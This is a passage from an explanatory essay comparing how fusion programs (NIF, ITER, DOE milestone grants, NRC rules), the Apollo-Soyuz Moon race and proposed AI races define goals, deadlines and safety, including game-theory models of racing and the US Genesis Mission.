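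In 1955, the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a plasma needs to produce useful energy. The answer depends on its density n, its temperature T and the time τ for which it holds its heat. The plasma loses energy at a rate of 3nT/τ. It heats itself at a rate of n²⟨σv⟩E/4, where ⟨σv⟩ describes how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. Self-heating covers the losses when

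nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩E).

At about 230 million degrees, the right-hand side is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic meter. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter, a tiny fraction of the density of air, would have to hold its heat for 1.6 seconds. Real plasmas have to exceed this minimum because they are cooler at the edges and contain impurities that radiate energy away. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the same density and temperature for the center of ITER's projected plasma, which would hold its heat for 3.7 seconds and should produce a gain of 10 but not ignition.

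They also warn that density and time can be traded for each other, but not for temperature. ITER will hold a thin plasma in magnetic fields for minutes, while NIF's lasers crush a fuel pellet to enormous density for about a ten-billionth of a second. Lawson's standard for a useful reactor was a gain of 2, not ignition.

### Which energy counts

On December 5, 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, about 1.5 times as much. The facility drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the lasers, roughly a hundred times the fusion energy, but news reports described the shot as the first controlled fusion experiment to produce more energy than it used.

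ITER's ratio changes in the same way. Besides the 50 megawatts of heating, the reactor may need about 300 megawatts of electricity to run, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*, and it will generate no electricity. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that a power plant could turn 40 percent of the fusion energy into electricity.

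| | Fusion energy or power | Divided by heating or laser energy | Divided by total input (approximate) | Electricity out, divided by total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIF, December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| NIF, April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ITER's goal | 500 MW | 10 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A narrower boundary makes the gain look higher. At OMEGA, a smaller laser at the University of Rochester, researchers reported that fusion had released more energy than the hottest part of the fuel contained. Wurzel and Hsu put the gain relative to the laser energy at 0.02.

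Each boundary is useful for answering a legitimate question. Dividing by laser energy makes sense for testing whether a pellet will burn, because NIF's designers never tried to make the lasers efficient. A utility would care about the last column, and NIF's yield would have to be almost 90 times its 2025 level for that column to reach 1. The public is misled when people announce a result measured at one boundary and listeners assume it was measured at another.

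None of these boundaries includes harm. A tritium leak from the building would not change a gain of 10, so a program with this kind of goal needs a separate safety requirement.

### The National Ignition Facility

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and it built the National Ignition Facility (NIF) mainly so that weapons scientists could study fusion without test explosions. Construction began in 1997. The project was supposed to cost a little over $1 billion and take about six years, but it cost $3.5 billion and took twelve.

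In 1997, a National Research Council committee set the test for success by defining ignition as more fusion energy out than laser energy in, a standard that differs from Lawson's and is easier for outsiders to check. Livermore, the weapons laboratory that runs NIF, then began a campaign to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Its computer models predicted success, but by the end of the campaign the best shots had yielded a few thousand joules, hundreds of times less than ignition required.

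The government moved more of the laser's time to weapons research, and Livermore's physicists changed the shape of the laser pulse and later the capsule's material and size. Managers could instead have redefined ignition, declared a lesser achievement good enough, or given up. A government review published in 2016 doubted that NIF would reach ignition within five years.

Wurzel and Hsu write that a shot on August 8, 2021 met the physical conditions for ignition, since the hot center of the fuel heated itself and began to burn the fuel around it. But it failed the test set in 1997 because it released only about 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Attempts to repeat it that year did worse. Because the test had stayed the same, nobody could say that the laboratory had loosened it when a shot passed in December 2022. By May 2025, eight shots had exceeded a gain of 1, and the best,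 in April of that year, reached 4.13.

As the years passed, the main tradeoff NIF's managers made was to accept more damage to the laser's glass optics. Engineers designed the laser to deliver 1.8 megajoules, and Livermore pushed it past 2, which damages the optics faster. Repairs are expensive, but nobody is inside the target chamber when the lasers fire, and the April 2025 yield was equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT. NIF missed its deadline by ten years, which hurt budgets and reputations.

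### ITER's dates

ITER's parties have also kept their numerical goal, though their schedule has slipped. The agreement's founders expected operation in 2016, but by that year the managers had a new plan for "first plasma" in December 2025. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) says that this plan had been unworkable for years, and that everyone concerned had known since October 2020 that the 2025 date was out of reach. It blames the pandemic, parts that nobody had made before, optimistic planning, and poor quality in design, manufacturing and "project culture".

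The size of the delay depends on the milestone, much as gain depends on the boundary.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation with a plasma | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 | Almost none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Start of deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

Headlines used the first row, while ITER's managers prefer the others. Both choices have some justification. The first plasma in the old plan was a brief hydrogen test at less than 1 percent of full current, so comparing it with the 2034 start overstates the delay. But the milestone in the fourth row is the one that leads to the goal, and reaching it depends on 13 more years without another large surprise.

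The new dates also conflict with the ITER agreement's expiry date. The agreement took effect in October 2007 and lasts 35 years, so it expires in 2042. Shutdown is due to begin in 2037, about two years before the machine would first burn tritium. The committee that considers an extension must be formed by October 2034, the year research starts, so it may have almost no results to judge by. A fixed expiry date makes little sense for a project whose schedule slips while its goal stays the same.

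### The hold on assembly and the defects

ITER's reaction chamber, the vacuum vessel, is a ring of nine steel sections and the first barrier that keeps radioactive material in. The sections are very hard to correct once they are welded together. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the French Nuclear Safety Authority briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. Shielding against fusion neutrons requires thick walls, and extra concrete adds weight that the building has to carry.

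Some vessel sections had arrived with edges out of shape, so the gaps between them were not what the welding procedure assumed. Later that year, inspectors found leaks in the thermal shield, a set of cooled panels that protects the very cold magnets from heat. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) traces the leaks to stress corrosion cracking, in which a chemical, here chloride residue, attacks metal under strain and causes it to crack. Workers couldn't remove the cracks, so they replaced all the cooling pipes. They repaired the vessel sections by building up the edges with new metal and milling them back to shape.

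Workers had already lowered one section into the assembly pit in May 2022. They lifted it out again the next year for repair.

Barabaschi had become ITER's director-general in late 2022, a few months after his predecessor died in office. He says the pause was useful because staff rechecked the assembly documents and learned from the earlier attempts. He is not a neutral source, but the repairs support his account. Assembly resumed in September 2024, and by mid-2025 workers had repaired four of the vessel sections with defective edges.

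ITER found the leaks in the shield through its own receiving inspection, a routine check that an ordinary factory would make. Its independent safety authority contributed by stopping people from taking an irreversible step while the evidence was incomplete. The promise of a first plasma in 2025 had given managers reasons to take that step.

### Dropping the first plasma

Although ITER had no rival and no deadline set by a president, its 2016 plan aimed to reach first plasma as rapidly as possible, according to the press summary. Important parts would not be ready by 2025, including the shield blocks and the divertor, a structure at the bottom of the vessel that takes the most intense heat. ITER would therefore have run a small test in an incomplete machine and then opened it up for four more stages of assembly. Barabaschi told reporters that the first plasma was "really rather symbolic,"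 according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

The first-plasma milestone was a proxy measure for seven governments that wanted some sign their money was producing a reactor. A brief hydrogen plasma would have provided one. The 2024 plan removes the milestone. Operation now starts with a nearly complete machine and 27 months of research with hydrogen and deuterium at up to full current. The plan also adds cold tests for some magnets before installation and more time for commissioning. The extra cost is about €5 billion.

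Under the old plan, even a weak early plasma would have shown nine years sooner whether the magnets, vacuum and controls worked together. The magnet tests provide only part of that information. But the old plan also meant dismantling the machine soon after it had run, and each reassembly would have risked damaging it.

Barabaschi also describes a "stepwise safety demonstration", in which ITER will make its case to the regulator in stages. This resembles Apollo's sequence of flights, since experience with hydrogen and deuterium can inform the case for tritium. The drawback, which was smaller for Apollo, is that ITER's members will have spent tens of billions of euros by the time it asks for permission to run at full power, so a refusal then would be far more painful than one in 2022.

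### From beryllium to tungsten

In 2024, ITER also changed the material of the first wall, the surface that faces the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. Stray beryllium atoms barely disturb the plasma, but beryllium melts at a much lower temperature than tungsten. Its dust causes an incurable lung disease, so workers inside the vessel would have needed strict protection.

ITER's stated reason for switching to tungsten is that future power plants will use it. The switch removes a hazard for workers but could make the goal harder to reach, because tungsten atoms that get into the plasma radiate its heat away. If the plasma then needed 60 megawatts of heating to make 500 megawatts, Q would be 8.3 and ITER would miss its target. ITER is installing more heating capacity partly to deal with such problems, but more heating doesn't improve Q.

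The wall for the first research phase will be temporary and have no water running through it. Plasmas in machines of this type can collapse suddenly and dump their energy on the wall, which is called a disruption. At full current, a beam of fast electrons can also drill into the surface. In a water-cooled wall, this could cause a leak inside the vessel. The temporary panels let operators learn to prevent disruptions while a failure would only damage some metal. Artemis's planners made a similar choice when they moved the first docking to Earth orbit.

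### ITER in late 2026

Workers installed the seventh of the nine modules, each a vessel section with its shield and two magnets, on November 25 and 26, 2026. In a 24-hour lift, they lowered about 1,400 tonnes between two modules already in place, with five centimeters to spare on either side. According to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 plan and the last two modules should be in place by the second quarter of 2027. Europe had delivered its final vessel section by early October, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports, and all the large core components are now on site. The next step is to weld the ring closed.

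Barabaschi attributes the pace to better cooperation and says it has not compromised safety or quality. His 2025 paper reports that the project completed all the work planned for 2024 and 2025, for somewhat less than the budget. This is real progress, though ITER's present managers wrote the plan it is beating, and that plan already allowed for the earlier mistakes. The welds will show whether the repairs worked, and the regulator will have a say in whether they pass.

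### Licensing or low hazard

In both programs the measurement was fixed and the date could move. NIF could not claim a gain above 1 without measuring it, and ITER's managers could not waive the required shape of a vessel section the way NASA waived its O-ring rule, because someone outside the project had to agree. When things went wrong, the programs could give up only time and money. The sums are large, but a late fusion machine doesn't strand anyone, and no head of government had promised one by the end of a decade.

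The evidence that nuclear licensing caused the delays is weaker than people in the industry sometimes suggest. The ITER Organization knew in 2020 that it would miss its 2025 date, more than a year before the French nuclear authority halted any work. Almost all the causes ITER lists are faults in manufacturing and planning. NIF answers to the Department of Energy and has no outside nuclear regulator, yet its budget tripled and it missed its goal by a decade. Licensing surely added some cost at ITER, where proving the shielding adequate takes years of analysis, but nobody has published a separate figure for it.

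Fusion's lack of accidents is probably due mostly to its lower hazards. A fission reactor can have a runaway chain reaction, and it keeps producing dangerous amounts of heat after it shuts down. A fusion reaction stops within seconds if anything goes wrong. NIF has fired thousands of shots under the same department that ran the weapons plants, without causing anything like the contamination at Hanford. That comparison suggests that a machine's hazards matter more than who oversees it, although NIF also had modern rules and far less radioactive material.

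ITER's clean record proves very little so far, because it has never held a plasma or any tritium and so has not been exposed to the hazards that worry regulators. *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts ITER's eventual maximum at 4,000 grams of tritium, about 40 million curies. Since tritium behaves like ordinary hydrogen and can become part of water, a release could reach people nearby. Licensing will matter most after 2039.

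### Paying by the milestone

The United States has taken a different approach with private companies. In 2023, the Department of Energy picked eight for its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program and set aside $46 million for the first 18 months. Each company agrees on a list of milestones with the department, covers at least half the cost, and receives public money only after the department confirms that it has met a milestone. The program is modeled on NASA's payments for cargo flights to the space station.

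| | ITER | Milestone program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One gain figure, set by treaty | Separate steps for each company toward a pilot plant |
| Who pays for an overrun | Member governments | The company and its investors |
| What happens after a missed target | A new plan and more money | No payment |
| Who can refuse on safety grounds | The French nuclear regulator | State or federal radiation regulators |

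The department's risk is small, because a company that fails costs taxpayers little. In the multitask model, though, paying for measured progress draws effort away from whatever the milestones omit. The grants are modest beside the hundreds of millions that some of these firms have raised, so investors create the stronger incentive. A company running out of cash has a stricter deadline than ITER ever had. The department could lessen the problem by making a finished safety analysis one of the milestones.

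The attraction is speed. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the eight, is building SPARC, a tokamak, which is the same ring-shaped type of machine as ITER. Wurzel and Hsu list its projected date as 2027, twelve years before ITER's.

### American rules for fusion machines

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could regulate these companies in three ways. It could apply the rules for fission reactors, apply the rules for radioactive material that cover hospitals and laboratories with particle accelerators, or start with the materials rules and move the more hazardous designs to the reactor rules. In April 2023 it chose the materials rules, and in 2024 Congress wrote the classification into law. The commission published its detailed proposal in February 2026, took comments until late May, and must finish by the end of 2027.

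The commission's reasoning is based on hazard. The machines contain no material that can sustain a chain reaction, they stop without intervention, and they need no emergency cooling afterward. The commission expects a credible accident to give a person offsite less than 1 rem, roughly the dose from three years of natural background radiation. An applicant whose machine could exceed that must have an emergency plan for the public. The threshold is comparable to Q, the measure of performance, because an engineer can calculate whether a design meets it.

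The weak point is that the estimates come largely from companies that have not yet built their machines. These companies told the commission to expect 5 to 10 million curies of tritium, well below ITER's figure but still a large amount. The commission can still add conditions to any license, and its staff must speak up if a new design looks much more dangerous than the present ones, but that safeguard depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

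Most of the licensing will fall to the states that regulate radioactive materials under agreements with the commission. Tennessee's rules took effect in June 2026 and were the first state fusion regulations in the US, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). On August 31 the state licensed Type One Energy, another of the eight companies, to build at a retired coal plant near Oak Ridge, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run* (2026). The governor joined the announcement and praised the "clear path" his state had made for fusion. The department that issued the license reports to him, so it is less independent than the French authority, even if its engineers are just as careful.

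Type One plans to build a prototype and then a 400-megawatt power plant that would be fully running by 2034, the year ITER expects to begin research. The company's date will probably slip, given the record of ITER and NIF, and the state will then find out how hard a private developer with impatient investors pushes for permission to start.

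## Racing a rival to a defined goal

ITER's members are building one machine together, so none of them gains by finishing ahead of another, but Apollo had a rival. When someone else may reach the goal first, a month spent on one more test can mean losing the race, which gives managers a reason to skip tests they would otherwise run. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out how strong that reason is, mostly with weapons, patents or artificial intelligence in mind. The race to the Moon is a useful check on their results because it is over and published records cover much of what happened on both sides.

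### Two teams and one finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own s, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

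A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as many points as the difference between the strongest and weakest possible teams.

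Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. This is less odd than it sounds, because a team may know its budget and staff but have no idea how hard the problem is. Both teams choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in the rival's place is worth s × e. However, in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the team has added ε to the chance of disaster. Cutting pays as long as

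s × e / μ > 1/2,

so both teams stop at s = μ/(2e), which is 0.5 here. The race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams could commit to complete safety, each would still win half the time and nothing would go wrong.

If every team's capability is public, a team that leads by Δ knows that its rival could overtake it by cutting corners. It therefore cuts its own safety until the rival no longer gains by overtaking, which happens at s = Δ/e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to go below 0.2, for an expected value of 0.2 at best. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the rival, because the leader has a 40 percent chance of success and the rival values that success half as much as its own. The leader chooses complete safety if its lead is at least e, and no safety if it has no lead.

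There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams are then more careful than weak ones because they expect to win anyway. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
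| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. With μ at 4, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, it falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

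Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that groups should merge, build trust and prefer technologies in which recklessness brings little advantage. The direction of these effects is more useful than the percentages, since nobody knows how to measure μ or e for a real contest.

### What the finish has to be like

The model assumes that there is one finish, that the competitor with the highest score is certain to reach it first, and that coming second is worth at most 1 − e, however close the race was. An agency that wants a larger share of satellite launches is in a different position, because it can lose one customer and win the next.

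Economists had already studied contests of this kind as patent races. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers modeled two players competing for one indivisible prize and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about the technology and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

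An experimental test, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the 1987 theory only limited support. Tied competitors invested more near the end, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as they made progress. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were close behind. These studies also measured effort rather than carelessness, and someone who works harder near the finish may be running extra tests.

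Later models changed the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, set the first of two states' chance of winning at

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m is the race's decisiveness. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 10. Under most conditions, a more decisive race is more dangerous, since cutting corners buys little when luck settles the outcome. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. Otherwise it tends to help, because states often discover that they are far apart and relax. They also let the eventual loser's tests cause harm, and found that everybody then takes less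 care.

Secrecy looks worse still in a contest that goes on for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once and can't make agreements, so they have nothing to gain from watching each other.

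The team that is behind may be the bigger danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard with little chance of winning, or little hatred of its rival, avoids risky technology until it catches up, while a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy takes the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in a laboratory game. Participants who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. The game has no engineers who can refuse to approve a decision, so it probably overstates how easily an organization turns reckless.

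### The Moon race had one runner

Landing on the Moon fits the model's goal very well. Everybody would know when it had been done, and the first country to do it would get nearly all the prestige. But in late 1962, when Kennedy told James Webb that NASA should put beating the Russians first, there was hardly a race. According to NASA, there was no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar program. The Soviet Union hadn't yet committed to a landing and didn't believe the Americans were serious.

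The pressure to hurry therefore came from what Kennedy believed about a rival. Better information would have shown a large American lead, which in the public version of the model allows a leader to be careful. That information would also have made the program harder to fund.

Kennedy tried twice to end the contest by proposing a joint mission, which in Armstrong's terms would have merged the teams. He first raised the idea with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna on June 3 and 4, 1961, ten days after asking Congress for a moon landing, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Kennedy proposed it again, publicly, at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev was unenthusiastic, Kennedy was killed two months later, and the Johnson administration let the idea drop early in 1964.

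On a September 1963 tape released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy told NASA administrator James Webb that putting a man on the Moon "really is a stunt" and not worth so many billions unless the program had a military use. He said support would return only if the Russians did something spectacular. Webb warned him that the budget cut Congress was considering would delay the landing by at least a year.

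This exposes a gap in the racing model, which fixes each team's capability in advance. The rivalry raised Apollo's capability because fear of the Russians persuaded Congress to fund it. That money later paid for the spare rockets and the thousands of acceptance tests that made the spacecraft safer after the fire. If Khrushchev had accepted, NASA would have had less reason to hurry, and perhaps much less money to check its work.

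### Soyuz 1

In August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet leadership committed to a lunar landing. Its Moon rocket, the N1, flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time.

The Soviet lunar plans depended on a new spacecraft, Soyuz. In its first three uncrewed launch attempts, between November 1966 and February 1967, one capsule destroyed itself during its return, one rocket exploded on the pad, and one capsule came down with a hole burned through its heat shield. On April 23, 1967, Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1. A second crew was to launch the next day and dock with him. After one of his solar panels failed to open, controllers canceled the second launch and brought him home early. The main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died on impact.

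Soviet officials had clear reasons to want Soyuz 1 launched in April 1967. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, in which time NASA had launched ten Gemini crews. May Day was a week away, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. There is much weaker evidence that anyone gave a direct order to ignore known dangers. In the best-known story, engineers listed 203 faults in a memorandum that never reached Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Vladimir Komarov died cursing the people who had sent him up. Historians have questioned this story, which comes from *Starman*, a 1998 biography of Yuri Gagarin, and relies on one former KGB officer's memories. Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of training the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was less confident than before earlier flights but had no strong grounds to object.

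The test record is better evidence of haste than the story. NASA's managers hadn't recognized the danger that caused the Apollo fire, whereas Soviet managers put a man in a spacecraft that had never completed a successful flight, at a time when Apollo was grounded and no American crew could fly for many months. That pause should have made them more careful if they thought they were ahead, but if they thought they were behind, it was a chance to catch up, which is when Stafford and his co-authors would expect a gamble. The anniversary could explain the timing equally well without any rivalry.

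Both countries then paused crewed flights, the Soviet Union for 18 months after Komarov's death and the United States for 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire. Each disaster killed the racing country's own people and left the survivors time to learn from it, whereas a disaster in the racing model is final and affects everyone.

### The case for racing to general AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, would far exceed them. Some Americans want their country to build AGI or ASI before China does. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first.

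*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else, militarily and economically. It also assumes that who gains this control matters a great deal, since an authoritarian state might use its dominance to end free elections permanently, and that other countries are racing or will. If all this is true, a country that holds back depends on a rival's goodwill for its security.

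Some supporters of racing argue that it would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the leader could use part of its lead for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong's formula supports him up to a point, since a leader's safety is Δ/e and a bigger lead therefore permits more caution. Supporters add that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and eventually to help with the research, so a general slowdown would also delay safety work. If AI can cure diseases and speed up growth, delay would also harm the people who would have benefited. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025),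 argues that accelerating development could even make relations between the great powers more stable.

### A finish that depends on the gap

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal state. Countries want larger economies, for example, but they aren't in a GDP race because economic growth has no such goal. In their view, the only possible finish line for an AI race is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. If AI doesn't provide one, a country that falls behind can catch up later, and losing is much less frightening.

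In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that reaching any particular level of technology would win the race. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Winning would then depend on the size of the lead. Leads are hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, copy it by training on its answers, or sabotage a data center. They are also hard to measure, because AI can't be counted like missiles, and two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

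When Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, both the United States and the Soviet Union knew the contest was over. A government racing toward a decisive advantage has no comparable criterion for success, so it can't easily tell when it can slow down. The risks of misuse and loss of control may also continue after it has "won".

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead grant that ASI would be decisive. For that to be true, it must improve too suddenly for anyone to keep up and be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Under those conditions, rivals have the most reason to attack first and engineers have the least time to learn to control the system. Successful espionage would erase the leader's advantage, but the rival might see force as its only option if espionage failed. A government that won the race would also have enough power to threaten its own democracy.

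Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against someone who wants a sudden, total victory. It is weaker against someone who expects gradual progress and only wants to stay a year ahead, but they say that position need not involve a race to artificial superintelligence.

### Whether the other side would hold back

Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to do what the other does. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

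| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | The same, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the risks of racing | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's change makes a race worse for everybody, but racing is still each country's best choice whatever its rival does. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above one in two. The amount of trust required depends on how bad one thinks a race would be, which the two sides dispute.

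Katzke and Futerman also give an example that supports their opponents' case. Suppose the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cares only about national survival and considers both outcomes equally bad will build ASI unless evidence about China changes its mind.

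Rendall and his co-authors think the evidence points toward restraint. China isn't obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The situation closely resembles 1962, and the Soviet Union did join the Moon race later, after Apollo was well under way. But public behavior is weak evidence about a program that a government would want to hide, and the Soviet lunar program was also secret.

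Critics of racing fear losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the technology. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list seven things an American national project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of going well, all seven would go well about 21 percent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and Barnett and Scher work for an institute that regards human extinction as the default result of building artificial superintelligence soon. Still, supporters of racing need an answer for each item.

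Rivals can sometimes cooperate without much trust. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side threatened both. Rendall and his co-authors want governments to share alignment research for the same reason. *The IAEA Solution* examines a stronger bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But sharing can backfire. Stafford and colleagues found that making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk by tempting rivals to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. Further improvements reliably reduce the risk only once the technology is already fairly safe.

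## What AI infrastructure programs are now told to achieve

In 2024, congressional advisers asked for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. A year later, President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that program, which the Department of Energy leads, applies AI to scientific research, and nobody has told its managers to build AGI. Its founding documents are the fullest specification any government has written so far for public AI infrastructure in the United States, so they are a good place to look for the six parts that Apollo and ITER had.

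### The order and its dates

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order by Trump, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary must build and run the American Science and Security Platform, which will join government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The platform is a capability to be maintained, and the order doesn't say when the work would be complete.

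He did set dates, all of them near the start:

| Deadline | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify the computers available |
| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models |
| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories |
| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
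| November 24 (one year) | Report to the president, then every year |

The August deadline is soft because the secretary only has to "seek" a demonstration, and only if there is money for it. A soft deadline has a safety advantage, because a manager who can miss it without disgrace has less reason to skip a check. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the department had unveiled the platform by November.

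The mission's best-known goal, doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, comes from the Department of Energy's press release *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), issued the same day as the order. The order itself doesn't include the goal, so the department could revise it without asking the president. The decade ends in November 2035, almost seven years after Trump's term does. Kennedy's deadline for the Moon landing also fell after his presidency, but by the end of his presidency Congress was already funding Apollo on a large scale.

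### What doubling would mean

Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, wants to double the output of what he calls a "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" within a decade, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. That would take growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Whether this is plausible depends on the measure. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth in an economy's productivity divided by the number of people doing research. By that measure, American research productivity has halved about every 13 years. To offset that decline and still double research productivity in a decade, AI would have to contribute an improvement of about 13 percent a year.

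Counting papers per researcher might give the opposite answer. AI makes papers much easier to write, so the count could double while the economists' measure kept falling. The department's announcements of the goal give neither a formula nor a starting value, and until the department chooses them, nobody can tell whether the program is on track.

Gil has offered other tests. Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* asked how he would know the mission had succeeded, since it has no single yes-or-no goal like the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's. He said it would produce 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked out about 200,000 shapes in 50 years, and AlphaFold predicted 200 million in two years. Gil also wants to leave a lasting platform, AI that is excellent at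 physics and chemistry, and graduates who can use it.

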